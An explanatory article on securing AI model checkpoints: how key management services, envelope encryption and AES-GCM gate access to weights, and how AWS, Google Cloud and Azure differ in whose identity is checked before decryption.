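# Key management service policies as the access gate for encrypted model checkpoints

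## Checkpoints, keys and the services that hold keys

A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Developers save the weights to disk many times during training and again at the end, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Anyone who can read a checkpoint can run the model. To prevent this, developers can encrypt the files and leave the keys with a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and uses them on request after checking each request against a policy. A person or program then needs two separate permissions to get a usable model. A storage permission allows reading, writing, listing or deleting the stored files, while a decrypt right allows its holder to have the KMS undo the encryption.

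### What a checkpoint contains

A large training run keeps thousands of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) busy for weeks, and some of them fail. The training program therefore saves its state at intervals in a checkpoint and restarts from the last good one. A clean restart requires more than the weights. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpointing system of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The system's checkpoints hold the weights, a second copy of them at full precision (32 bits per number), and two running averages for each weight, which are kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. They also hold small items such as the step count, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data.

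As an example, a hypothetical model might have one trillion parameters, or learned numbers. This size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
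| The optimizer's two running averages | 8 | 8 TB |
| Full training state | 14 | 14 TB |

Estimates of checkpoint size per parameter vary. NVIDIA gives 782 GB for a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, which works out to 12 bytes per parameter, while Lockwood, a storage engineer, uses 16 bytes as a rule of thumb. The 2 TB figure is the relevant one for theft, because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

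NVIDIA describes saving a checkpoint every 30 minutes as standard practice. At that pace the example run writes 48 checkpoints a day and 1,440 in a 30-day month, which take up about 20 petabytes if the developer keeps them all. Real runs produce similar numbers; Lockwood analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production training jobs, or about 2,000 per job.

### From accelerator memory to the object store

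A checkpoint starts out in pieces across the accelerators' memory, because no single chip can hold a model of this size. The program first copies the pieces into host memory, the ordinary memory of the servers that house the accelerators. In the scheme *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes, a background process then writes them to disk while training continues.

The choice of disk depends on the developer. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of one reinforcement-learning system, the full checkpoint goes to a fast drive inside the training server instead of the shared file system, which every server in a cluster can reach. A save takes about 70 seconds this way, but the checkpoint is lost if the operators replace the server. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small incremental checkpoints in the memory of the server and its neighbours and sends the heavier full ones to remote storage.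 According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance's users pick local disks for debugging and networked file systems for formal training runs. Checkpoints can then go to an object store, a cloud service such as Amazon's S3 that holds whole files under names and delivers them over the network, and inference servers can fetch their weights from there.

So one checkpoint can exist in several places at once, and encryption in the object store does not protect a copy on a local drive. Some copies are also more useful to a thief than others. The system in *FlashNext-RL* writes a separate export with only the weights, at 16 bits each, which corresponds to the 2 TB file in the example. An earlier version of that export assembled the whole model, about 225 GiB, in one server's memory before writing it out. Engineers at ByteDance used to run extra jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it for a different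 number of chips and uploaded the result, leaving another copy in storage each time.

Programs do nearly all of this copying, and each has to prove to the storage service which program it is. The account under which it does so is its machine identity. Four of them touch the example model:

- The training job computes the weights. It reads a saved checkpoint only when it restarts, and then it needs all 14 TB.
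- The checkpoint writer saves the 14 TB. It may be no more than a few threads inside the training job, like the threads that write the export in *FlashNext-RL*, and then it shares the job's identity. A developer can also give it one of its own.
- An evaluation job loads the 2 TB of weights and tests how good the model is at that stage.
- An inference server loads the same 2 TB and answers users' requests.

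Most checkpoint reads seem to come from jobs other than the one that wrote the checkpoint. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 19,844 cases in which an evaluation job had to rearrange a checkpoint for its own set of chips, 13,080 in which a later training stage did, and only 1,870 in which a pre-training run did so to resume. The count leaves out restarts on an unchanged set of machines, so it understates how often training jobs read their own checkpoints. Even so, the access policy has to admit many readers, a large share of them evaluation jobs, because a rule that let only the training job read checkpoints would stop evaluation.

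### Why one copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, says that a thief who has a model's weights needs little more than the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Many employees have to know the architecture, and it may be possible to infer it from the structure of the weights. Rebuilding the model without the weights takes the training data, the algorithms and the full computing budget. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

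When someone copies a file, its owner still has the original and may not notice, and no one can take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

RAND considers the size of the files an advantage for defenders, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot or block than a leaked document. This advantage is limited, because a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer the 2 TB in the example in 27 minutes. The thief can also take any of the 1,440 checkpoints, and the later ones will be nearly as good as the last.

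*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights with research know-how, which sits in code, chat messages and people's heads. Weights are discrete files, which helps the defender, because a company can gather them on a few secured servers and can encrypt them, unlike what a researcher remembers.

### Credentials, insiders and ciphers

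Breaking the cipher is one of the least likely ways to read an encrypted checkpoint. RAND calls the ability to do it "very costly and quite rare" and expects only a few capable states to succeed against foundational encryption schemes. But it notes that attackers may more easily find a weak link in the surrounding key generation, key management and handling of login tokens. Ordinary credentials are also far cheaper to get. RAND mentions a phishing service that defeats multifactor authentication and rents for $400 a month. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

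The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of breaches in general. For the first time in the study's 19 years, software vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) gives the shares as 31% for vulnerabilities and 13% for credentials. Those figures count only the first step of an attack. Passwork, which has a stake because it sells password-management software, reports from the same study that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

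For a checkpoint, the two routes tend to merge. An attacker who breaks into an inference server through a software flaw can often act under that server's machine identity. The KMS then receives what looks like a routine request from the server, so the attacker does not need to break the cipher.

Recent cases at AI companies fit this, since each involved employees' accounts or someone the company had hired, though none is a known theft of weights. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from late 2026, describes how researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and from there reached internal systems, including a repository with most of the company's code. OpenAI says the repository does not contain the weights. In January a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing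 thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

### What a KMS and an HSM do

Encryption at rest means that software scrambles a file before writing it to disk, so that only the matching key can restore it. A stolen drive or misdirected backup is then useless without the key. This does not protect weights in use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a server has to decrypt the weights fully to run the model, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers cannot yet handle the scale.

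Encryption also reduces the amount of data that the developer of the example model has to keep secret, from 2 TB to a key of typically 32 bytes. But a key that small is easy to copy. If every inference server kept its own copy, an intruder on any one of them could take the key and then read every file it protects for as long as those files exist.

A KMS keeps master keys inside the service, so the developer doesn't have to hand them out. A program that needs something decrypted sends a request, and the service checks it, decrypts the data and returns the result. The program and the service exchange only the small data key that encrypts the checkpoint, not the 14 TB checkpoint itself. For stronger protection, the KMS can keep its master keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. An intruder with full control of the server next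 to the HSM could still request that it use a key, but could not extract the key.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a KMS changes the condition for decrypting a model from "knowing the key" to "having authorization in the KMS API policy", where the API is the set of requests that the service accepts. This helps because a company can withdraw an authorisation but cannot take back a key that someone has copied. However, the safety of the weights then depends on a policy document and on whoever may edit it. RAND calls for a key management system from the second of its five security levels for weights, so the arrangement counts as basic practice.

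### How a cloud service authorises a request

Cloud services decide whether to allow a request based on who is asking, the action requested, the resource involved and the conditions of the request. Suppose an inference server starts up and needs the example model's latest weights. In the simplest arrangement, the server decrypts the weights itself and makes two requests.

The first request goes to the object store. The caller is the inference server's machine identity, the action is to read, and the resource is the 2 TB file. A condition might be that the request comes from the company's own network. The second request goes to the KMS. The caller is the same, but the action is to decrypt and the resource is a master key. The condition might be proof of which software the server is running. Each service applies its own rules, so the KMS can deny the second request even if the object store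 has approved the first.

Amazon Web Services, the large cloud company, publishes its rules for the second decision. According to AWS's *KMS key access and permissions*, nobody has any permission on a key by default. Some rule has to give the permission explicitly, and no rule may deny it. The permission can come from three places:

- The key policy is a document attached to the master key. Every key has one, and AWS writes a default version if the customer supplies none.
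- Policies attached to the caller's own identity also count, but only if the key policy allows them to.
- A grant is a separate, revocable permission to use one master key. AWS recommends grants with a time limit where the customer cannot name the callers in advance or where the callers change often, which describes short-lived evaluation jobs rather well.

A company may also keep its keys in one cloud account and run its servers in another. In that case, both the key policy and a policy in the caller's account must allow the request.

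This procedure verifies that a request carries valid credentials for the inference server, but it cannot establish whether the server's own software or an intruder on the machine created the request.

If authorisation in the KMS is the condition for reading a model, the decrypt right, not the storage permission, decides who can read a checkpoint. A backup tool or a storage administrator could copy all 1,440 files of the example run without being able to read them, so the few identities with a decrypt right would be the ones to watch. Watching only those identities may not be enough, however. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's policy and decrypts them, without having held a decrypt right at the start. The KMS also controls access only to copies that the developer encrypted under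 that key. A program that reads an unencrypted checkpoint from a training server's local drive does not need to contact the KMS.

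## How envelope encryption protects a checkpoint

Envelope encryption protects a checkpoint by encrypting its files with a data key, which the KMS then encrypts with a master key. Encrypting the data key is called wrapping, and decrypting it is called unwrapping, so a decrypt right is permission to have the KMS unwrap a data key.

### Writing and reading a file

AWS documents the steps for S3, which can encrypt files after it receives them (server-side encryption). A developer's own program can follow the same steps before it uploads anything, which is client-side encryption. In both cases the program that does the encrypting writes a file as follows:

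1. It requests a data key from the KMS and names the master key to use.
2. The KMS generates a random data key, wraps a copy of it under the master key, and returns both the plain key and the wrapped copy.
3. The program encrypts the file with the plain key.
4. It stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted file.
5. It erases the plain key from memory.

To read the file, a program sends the wrapped data key to the KMS. The KMS checks the request against its policy, unwraps the key and returns it. The program then decrypts the file and erases the unwrapped key.

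Both layers fit into short formulas. W stands for the weights, D for the data key, M for the master key, and E(k, x) for x encrypted under the key k. Writing produces an encrypted file C and a wrapped key K:

C = E(D, W)

K = E(M, D)

Reading starts with the wrapped key:

D = E⁻¹(M, K)

W = E⁻¹(D, C)

The KMS computes only the two lines that contain M, so it handles D and K, which are tiny, and never W or C. According to AWS, its KMS encrypts at most 4 KB per request, so encrypting 2 TB of weights directly would take about 490 million requests.

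A thief who copies everything in storage gets C and K but cannot unwrap K without a decrypt right, so the wrapped key can safely be stored next to the file. The plain data key D is exposed while it is in a machine's memory, once during writing and again at every read. The KMS cannot enforce the erasure in step 5, so an intruder who alters the program to keep D can decrypt that file from then on without contacting the KMS.

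### AES-GCM

AWS's KMS wraps data keys with a cipher called AES-GCM, and client-side libraries commonly use the same cipher for the files. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specified it for NIST, the US standards agency. AES-GCM provides authenticated encryption, which hides the content and also reveals whether anyone has changed it. The first formula above, written out in full, is

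(C, T) = AES-GCM(D, N, A, W)

N is a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. A stands for labels that remain readable but can't be altered without detection. When a KMS wraps a data key, A holds the encryption context, a set of labels such as the file's name. Whoever unwraps the key must supply exactly the same labels. T is the tag, a checksum, normally 16 bytes long, that only a holder of the key can compute.

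AES scrambles one block of 16 bytes at a time. GCM does not apply it to the weights themselves. It applies AES to the nonce followed by a counter, which yields a stream of random-looking blocks, and combines each of these with a block of weights by exclusive-or (⊕), an addition of bits without carrying:

Cᵢ = Wᵢ ⊕ AES(D, N, i + 1)

The tag is a polynomial over the encrypted blocks:

T = AES(D, N, 1) ⊕ X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H

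Here X₁ to Xₘ are the labels, the encrypted blocks and their lengths, and H is a secret value computed from the data key. The reader recomputes T and rejects the file if the result differs from the stored tag. Without this check, flipping a bit in the encrypted file would flip the same bit in the decrypted weights.

The scheme fails badly if a nonce repeats. Suppose the writer encrypts two successive checkpoints under the same key and nonce. The random-looking stream is then identical for both, and it cancels out when someone combines the two encrypted files:

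C ⊕ C′ = W ⊕ W′

If two checkpoints are encrypted in GCM mode with the same key and nonce, a thief who steals both can learn which bits differ between them. If he also has one of them unencrypted, he can recover the other. Dworkin adds that an attacker can probably work out the hash subkey, H, and then compute valid tags for altered files. He considers unique nonces almost as important as a secret key.

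### Size limits and numbered chunks

The 32-bit counter limits a single message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, or about 68.7 GB. (AWS gives the same figure, but its post mislabels 16-byte blocks as bytes.) The example model's 2 TB of weights would need at least 30 messages, and the full 14 TB training state at least 204.

A second limit applies to the number of encryptions under each key. If the program picks its 96-bit nonces at random, the chance that two match after q encryptions is roughly q²/2⁹⁷, or 2⁻³³ for q = 2³². Dworkin requires this chance to stay at or below 2⁻³² and therefore allows at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) encryptions per key with random nonces. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops called this limit a significant problem because busy applications have to change keys often. NIST asked for views on two remedies: a variant of GCM with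 blocks twice as long, which could allow 2⁶⁴ encryptions, and a standard way to derive a fresh key and nonce for each message.

For the wrapping layer, AWS KMS derives a one-off key for each encryption request by combining the master key with a new 128-bit random number. It encrypts with this derived key, so a master key can serve for far more than 2³² requests.

Splitting files into chunks is useful even when they are smaller than 68.7 GB. If the 2 TB of weights are stored in 512 files, each file is 3.9 GB, and with a single tag per file the loader would have to process all 3.9 GB before it could verify the first byte. With a tag on every chunk, the loader can verify each piece as it arrives, or fetch only the part it needs. Dworkin also advises against very long messages because the odds of a forgery grow with length. For the longest permitted message and a full 16-byte tag, those odds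 are still around 2⁻⁹⁶, so message length matters for forgery mainly with shorter tags.

The AWS Encryption SDK, a client-side library, splits data into 4 KB chunks by default and uses each chunk's number as its nonce. A moved or duplicated chunk then fails its tag check because its number doesn't match its position. Numbering also guarantees that nonces don't repeat within a file, which random selection does not. The 14 TB training state makes about 3.4 billion chunks, so with random nonces a data key could cover only one checkpoint.

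Numbering the chunks causes a problem when several files share a data key, because chunk 1 of each file would have the same key and nonce. The AWS library avoids this by deriving a separate key for each message from the data key and a random value. Dworkin describes another method, which reserves part of the nonce (he suggests the first 32 bits) for a number that identifies the device or context and uses the rest as a counter. Either method needs care because a training run writes its checkpoint from many machines at once and sometimes crashes halfway. A restarted writer may have no record of which numbers it has already used, so requesting a new data key is probably safest.

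### One data key per file or one per checkpoint

Suppose the developer runs 100 replicas (identical copies) of the inference service, and each loads the same 512 weight files. The number of unwrap calls depends on how many files share a data key.

| Each data key covers | Unwrap calls to start 100 replicas | What one leaked data key opens |
|---|---|---|
| One file | 51,200 | 3.9 GB, or 1/512 of the weights |
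| One checkpoint | 100 | All 2 TB, a working model |
| The whole training run | 100 | All 1,440 checkpoints of the month |

The counts include one caller per replica, but a model of this size may occupy several servers. With a key per checkpoint, each server would probably make its own call.

When the developer rolls out a new model, all 51,200 calls may arrive within minutes. The KMS has to handle that burst, and each replica needs 512 successful responses instead of one. When S3 encrypts the files, it gives each one its own data key. To use one key for all 512 files, the developer has to encrypt them before the upload. Alternatively, S3 can create the file keys from a temporary bucket-level key, which AWS says can cut request costs by up to 99%.

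Encrypting each file with its own key limits the damage if one key leaks, since a thief can't run a model with 1/512 of its weights. But keys seldom leak one at a time. An inference server that loads the whole model has all 512 unencrypted keys in memory at some point, and soon afterwards the unencrypted weights. Someone who steals the server's machine identity can have the KMS unwrap all 512 keys. Separate keys help most when a machine needs only some of the files. For example, a server might run a quarter of the model's layers and never request the keys to the rest.

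Going from one key per checkpoint to one per run is harder to justify, because it saves no calls when a new model goes into service. It also makes it necessary to consider a limit on total data. The more data a program encrypts under one AES-GCM key, the better an attacker's chance of telling which of two possible contents a file holds. AWS puts this chance at 50% for the ceiling of 2⁶⁸ bytes that NIST suggests, and keeps its own below 2⁻³². Because the chance grows with the square of the amount of data, staying below AWS's threshold limits a key to about 6.4 petabytes, or nine days of the example run's checkpoints. However, using a key per checkpoint limits the damage from a leak less than the table suggests, since any of the later checkpoints is nearly as good as the last.

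A developer can also combine the two finer options. The KMS wraps one key per checkpoint, and the loader derives the 512 file keys from that key with a one-way function. The replicas then make 100 calls, and a leaked file key decrypts only its own file.

### Rotating the master key

Many security policies require companies to rotate their keys regularly. When a KMS rotates a master key, it creates new secret material but keeps the key's name and policy. The KMS wraps new data keys under the new version, M₂. Wrapped keys already in storage still need the old version, M₁, and the KMS picks the right version automatically. AWS keeps every old version until the customer deletes the whole master key.

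Rotating the master key therefore doesn't replace the data keys of existing checkpoints or re-encrypt their files, as AWS notes in its documentation, and it doesn't help against a leaked data key. The last step of reading a checkpoint, W = E⁻¹(D, C), doesn't use the master key, so a thief who has the data key and the encrypted file can decrypt the checkpoint without the KMS, even if his decrypt right is withdrawn.

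A developer can also rewrap the data keys by having the KMS unwrap each one and wrap it again under a different master key. With one data key per checkpoint, this takes 1,440 small operations for the month's files. Rewrapping lets the developer move checkpoints to a master key with a stricter policy, but the data keys themselves don't change, so a leaked one still decrypts its checkpoint. Anyone who is allowed to use the old master key can also still unwrap old copies of the wrapped keys.

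After a data key leaks, the developer can protect the file only by decrypting it, encrypting it again under a new data key and deleting the old version. In S3 this means reading and rewriting every object, which would come to 20 petabytes for the whole month of the example run. This doesn't help if the thief has already copied the encrypted file, because the old data key will always open that copy.

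Rotating a KMS key protects checkpoints written afterwards if someone has extracted the old version, M₁, from the service. AWS therefore slightly overstates its case when it argues that rotation adds no security because old versions stay usable. It recommends against rotation unless a regulation or contract demands it, and this advice depends on its view that the design of its KMS already removes most of the risk of extraction. A developer who accepts that view has little reason to rotate. For one who doubts it, the benefit of rotation also depends on whether the intruder could extract the new version, M₂, in the same way.

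### CryptoTensors

Envelope encryption can also be built into the model file itself. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to Safetensors, a common format for publishing model weights. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor (a block of numbers such as one weight matrix), its shape and its position in the file. The numbers follow the header. In a CryptoTensors file, each tensor can have its own data key, and the header also holds the wrapped keys, nonces and tags, along with access rules and a digital signature over the whole header. These additions take up about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for a model with 32 billion parameters.

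The header stays readable so that existing software can find individual tensors and decrypt only those it uses. But anyone who gets the file can also read the names and shapes of all the tensors, which reveal much of the architecture.

To open a file, the loader first checks the signature and then the local access rules, such as whether it is running on an approved device. It then sends the header and measurements of the machine it runs on to a key broker, a server that releases keys under set conditions. The broker checks the signature and a second set of rules. If both checks pass, it returns the master key, which the loader uses to unwrap the data keys.

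In this last step CryptoTensors differs from a KMS, which never releases its master key. Once a loader has received the master key, it can unwrap the data key of every tensor in every file that uses it, and the broker can no longer prevent it. In practice this master key works like a data key for however many checkpoints the developer uses it on. Each replica needs only one request despite the hundreds of data keys, but a compromised loader exposes as much as it would with a single key. A developer could reduce this risk by using a different master key for each checkpoint and keeping those keys wrapped in a KMS.

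Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of loading with models from the Qwen3 family and two widely used inference programs.

| Qwen3-32B loaded in | Plain Safetensors | Encrypted CryptoTensors | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 14.6 times |
| Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 5.1 times |

The paper reports an average loading slowdown of about 8 times for vLLM, but its loading times for the six models work out to slowdowns of between 6 and 20 times, with an average of 13. Once a model was in memory, encryption made hardly any difference, and vLLM's text generation speed stayed within 3% of the baseline.

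Most of the extra loading time comes from the implementation. For a tensor of about 300 MiB, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds total, and copying data in memory and converting it for Python took nearly all the rest. At that rate, decrypting the example model's 2 TB would take about six minutes on one machine, and less if several machines shared the work. The baseline also looks too fast. Reading a 32-billion-parameter model in 7.6 seconds requires more than 8 GB per second, far beyond the ordinary hard disk in the test server, so the files must have come largely from a cache in memory. A replica that fetches its weights over a network would wait longer with or without encryption, and the relative slowdown would be smaller.

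Encryption also increased the time needed to save the 32-billion-parameter model from 77 to 150 seconds, and raised peak memory use by half. Here too, copying accounts for most of the difference.

The threat model in CryptoTensors assumes that the attacker has the complete file but none of the keys, and that the key broker is trustworthy. Protecting the broker and distributing keys are out of scope. The paper therefore covers attacks on a copied file, which is the easier case for any sound encryption scheme. It provides no evidence on stolen machine identities or on administrators who change the rules for releasing keys.

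### Key commitment

A valid AES-GCM tag doesn't guarantee that the reader has used the original key. Someone who chooses two keys in advance can construct one encrypted file that passes the tag check under both and decrypts to different contents. Each block Xᵢ contributes one term to the sum that produces the tag, so the forger can make the tags under both keys match by solving a simple equation for a single block. Cryptographers call this the "invisible salamanders" attack. A scheme has key commitment if only the original key can open a file, which rules out this attack.

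In December 2025, AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* disclosed that the company's S3 encryption clients for Java, Go, .NET, C++, PHP and Ruby lacked key commitment in one configuration. These client-side libraries normally store the wrapped data key in the encrypted file's metadata, but customers can choose to store it in a separate "instruction file" instead. An attacker who replaced the instruction file could make the library decrypt the file with a different data key. AWS offered no workaround other than upgrading. It released the fix in two stages, first a minor version that can read files with key commitment and then a major version that also writes them, so that customers could update their readers before their writers.

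The attack has demanding preconditions. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client for Java has a Key Commitment Issue* (2025), the attacker must be able to create a rogue wrapped key that decrypts the existing file to the content he wants, and must have permission to upload a new instruction file. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10, with no loss of confidentiality and a high impact on integrity. For a checkpoint, this means the flaw does not help anyone steal the weights, but it could cause an inference server to load something other than what the developer saved.

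It is also hard to make one encrypted checkpoint decrypt to two working models under two different keys. The attacker would probably have to write the original file, because both contents have to fit the same encrypted blocks. Once the attacker has chosen the two keys, the first content determines the second bit by bit, so a sensible weight in one becomes noise in the other. A file that held two working models would need large stretches that each loader ignores. A malicious checkpoint writer might attempt this to show evaluators one model and users another, but would have easier ways to do harm.

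The usual remedy, key commitment, adds little overhead. The writer derives a short value from the data key and stores it with the file, and the reader derives the value again and compares the two. The AWS Encryption SDK, which isn't one of the six libraries in the bulletin, does this by default, according to AWS. But key commitment doesn't prevent an attacker from replacing the encrypted file and its wrapped key together. The attacker needs only permission to write to storage and to request data keys, and the KMS will later unwrap the attacker's key for any authorised reader. A signature such as the one in the CryptoTensors header would expose the swap, unless the attacker also has the signing key.

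## Decrypt rights against storage permissions

The case for treating decrypt rights as the chokepoint for a developer's checkpoints has four premises:

1. An encrypted checkpoint is useless without its data key.
2. Only the KMS can unwrap the data key.
3. Before unwrapping it, the KMS checks the identity of whoever is going to read the checkpoint.
4. Few identities hold the decrypt right.

If all of this is true, a developer can be fairly relaxed about storage permissions and concentrate on a short list of names in one key policy. The argument is strongest on the cryptography and weakest in its claim that the KMS checks the permissions of the actual reader. Whether it does depends on the storage service, and on Google's and Microsoft's clouds the KMS normally checks the storage service's permissions instead.

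### What an encrypted copy is worth

An intruder is unlikely to be able to read an AES-GCM file without its random 32-byte data key, but can still exploit access to the encrypted files. Their total size, at two bytes per weight, reveals roughly how many parameters the model has. An intruder with the right storage permissions can also delete all 1,440 checkpoints of the example run without any decrypt right. Google Cloud encrypts object names and most other metadata with its own keys, so someone with those permissions can still list and delete objects after the customer has disabled or destroyed the master key.

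A thief can also decrypt a stolen checkpoint long after copying it, because the KMS will unwrap its data key for any authorised caller as long as the master key exists. If he copies the checkpoint in March and obtains a decrypt right by September, he can read it then, even if he has lost his storage permission. Destroying the master key prevents this, but it also makes the developer's own copies unreadable.

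With server-side encryption, a thief who goes through the storage service never receives an encrypted copy. S3 either decrypts the file and sends the plain contents or refuses the request, so a backup tool without a decrypt right gets an error message instead of 2 TB of ciphertext. To get the encrypted bytes, a thief would have to remove drives from a data centre or break into the storage service itself. A thief is much more likely to end up with unreadable files when they were encrypted client-side. The protection of files that the service encrypts depends on whom the service will decrypt them for.

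### Files that the developer's key does not cover

The KMS can only control access to files whose data keys it has wrapped. Since January 2023, S3 has encrypted every new upload, but by default it uses keys that S3 manages. According to AWS, the customer has to choose KMS keys explicitly. Under the default, there is no separate decrypt right, so anyone with permission to read a file gets its decrypted contents.

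For KMS to restrict which S3 readers can decrypt a checkpoint, the customer must create the key and write its policy. If the customer chooses KMS encryption without naming a key, S3 uses one that AWS creates and manages in the customer's account. The customer cannot edit that key's policy, which lets every identity in the account with S3 access use the key.

Two mistakes can put a checkpoint under the wrong key:

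- A writer may omit the key from its upload request. A rule on the storage bucket can reject any upload that doesn't specify the intended key, and AWS publishes an example of a similar rule.
- A writer in another cloud account may refer to the key by its short name, or alias. The KMS looks up the alias in the writer's account, so the file can end up encrypted under a key that belongs to the writer and not to the owner of the bucket. Whoever controls the writer's account then decides who can decrypt the checkpoint. AWS recommends using the key's full identifier to avoid this.

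Customers can also choose to bypass the KMS. S3 and Google Cloud Storage both accept encryption keys that the customer sends with each request. The storage service encrypts or decrypts the file with that key, without any KMS permission check. Anyone with a copy of the key and storage permission to read the file can decrypt it.

### Whose identity the KMS checks

Suppose an evaluation job downloads the example model's weights from S3, where they are encrypted under the developer's own KMS key. S3 first checks that the job may read the file. It then sends the wrapped data key to the KMS on the job's behalf, and the KMS checks whether the job itself has a decrypt right. AWS says this right is required for any download of a KMS-encrypted file. If the check passes, S3 decrypts the weights and sends them to the job, which never sees the data key.

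Bucket-level keys, which reduce the number of KMS requests, make this check coarser. S3 still obtains a key at least once for each requester, so one identity can't use another's decrypt right. But S3 keeps the key for a limited time and can use it for other files without a new KMS request. With bucket-level keys, the labels that S3 passes to the KMS also identify only the bucket, not the individual file.

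In Google Cloud, by contrast, an administrator gives the right to encrypt and decrypt to a service agent, an account through which Cloud Storage acts for a customer's project, according to *Use customer-managed encryption keys*. Readers need only permission to get objects from storage. When someone requests a file, the service agent decrypts it automatically, as long as the agent still has that right and the key is active. The KMS checks the service agent's right rather than the reader's, so it doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an evaluation job's storage permission.

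On Microsoft's Azure, the customer's key is one step further from the data. Azure Storage encrypts the contents of a storage account under an account encryption key and wraps that key with the customer's key. Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption* describes how an administrator allows a machine identity associated with the storage account to wrap and unwrap keys. Azure Storage uses this identity whenever it needs the account encryption key. As on Google's service, the request to use the customer's key doesn't identify the reader.

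A little set notation makes the difference clear. Let S be the set of identities that may read the stored file, and K the set of identities with a decrypt right. The identities that can read the weights are then

- on S3 with the developer's own KMS key: S ∩ K, those in both sets
- on Google Cloud Storage and Azure Storage: all of S, as long as the storage service's own identity is in K, and otherwise nobody.

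Suppose 40 identities in the example company may read the bucket, including backup tools, clean-up scripts and storage administrators. Only the training job, the evaluation job and the inference server also have a decrypt right. On S3, only those three can read the weights, but on the other two services all 40 can, however strictly the developer limits direct use of the key.

In S3, an identity needs both the storage permission and the decrypt right to read an encrypted checkpoint, so the shorter list sets the limit. If only 3 identities had the storage permission and 40 had the decrypt right, the storage permission would be the tighter limit, and at most 3 identities could read the checkpoint. In practice, the list of identities with the decrypt right can usually be the shorter one, because many tools have to move, count or delete files without reading their contents.

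### The off switch

On Google's and Microsoft's services, the KMS does let a customer cut off everyone at once by disabling a key. Google Cloud then blocks downloading, copying or rewriting any file encrypted under that key. Microsoft says that on Azure, operations that read or write the data or its metadata fail for all users.

In the example, the developer could stop a theft in progress by disabling the key as soon as it noticed an unusual download. The thief would get no further files, and the inference servers would keep running because the weights are already in their memory. But a server that crashed could not reload the model, and the training job's next save, at most half an hour away, would fail. A developer is therefore likely to hesitate before disabling the key on a weak suspicion.

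The amount of data blocked by revoking a key depends on how the developer has assigned its keys. Google Cloud lets customers choose a default key for each bucket and a different one for any single object, so the developer could block one checkpoint and leave the rest accessible. Microsoft notes that revoking the customer's key on Azure blocks access to every object stored in the account.

However, separate keys don't help the KMS distinguish between readers. On these two services, the developer has to do that with storage permissions, and the bucket's access list is the one to keep short.

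### Disks, file systems and client-side encryption

Many checkpoints are stored on disks or shared file systems rather than in an object store. When a server attaches an encrypted disk, the KMS decrypts the disk's data key. The host then keeps that key in memory and decrypts whatever the server reads, so the files appear unencrypted to every program on the server. File permissions on the server control which programs can open them, and the encryption does not protect against an intruder who is logged in to the server. On Amazon's virtual disks, disabling the master key has no immediate effect on a disk that is already attached, because the host no longer needs the KMS.

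Shared file systems usually work similarly. The file service obtains the key and then applies file permissions to each user. Azure Files, Microsoft's shared file service, relies on the storage account's identity, as Azure's object storage does.

With client-side encryption, the KMS again checks the identity of the reader. The program that loads the model requests the data key under its own identity and decrypts the weights itself. This works with any storage service, since the service handles only ciphertext. Microsoft lists encryption before upload among the options for Azure. Reading the weights requires both a copy of the encrypted file and a decrypt right, so although backups and stolen copies may put the file in more hands, only the 3 identities with a decrypt right can read the weights.

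With client-side encryption, the developer has to write or adopt a loader that manages keys and nonces correctly. The loader receives the plain data key, so a compromised loader could keep the key and use it after the decrypt right is withdrawn. Under server-side encryption on S3, the loader does not receive the key, and withdrawing the right stops further downloads, though bucket-level keys may delay this.

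| Where the checkpoint is | Whom the KMS checks | When | What separates one reader from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, developer's own KMS key | The identity requesting the file | At download, or at least once per requester with bucket-level keys | Storage permission and decrypt right |
| S3, key that AWS manages in the account | The requester, but the policy admits everyone S3 admits | As above | Storage permission |
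| S3, default encryption | Nobody | Never | Storage permission |
| Google Cloud Storage, customer's key | The service agent | When the agent has to decrypt a file | Storage permission |
| Azure Storage and Azure Files, customer's key | The storage account's identity | When the service unwraps the account key | Storage or file permission |
| Mounted encrypted disk | The identity that attaches the disk, or the host acting for it | When the server attaches it | File permissions on the server |
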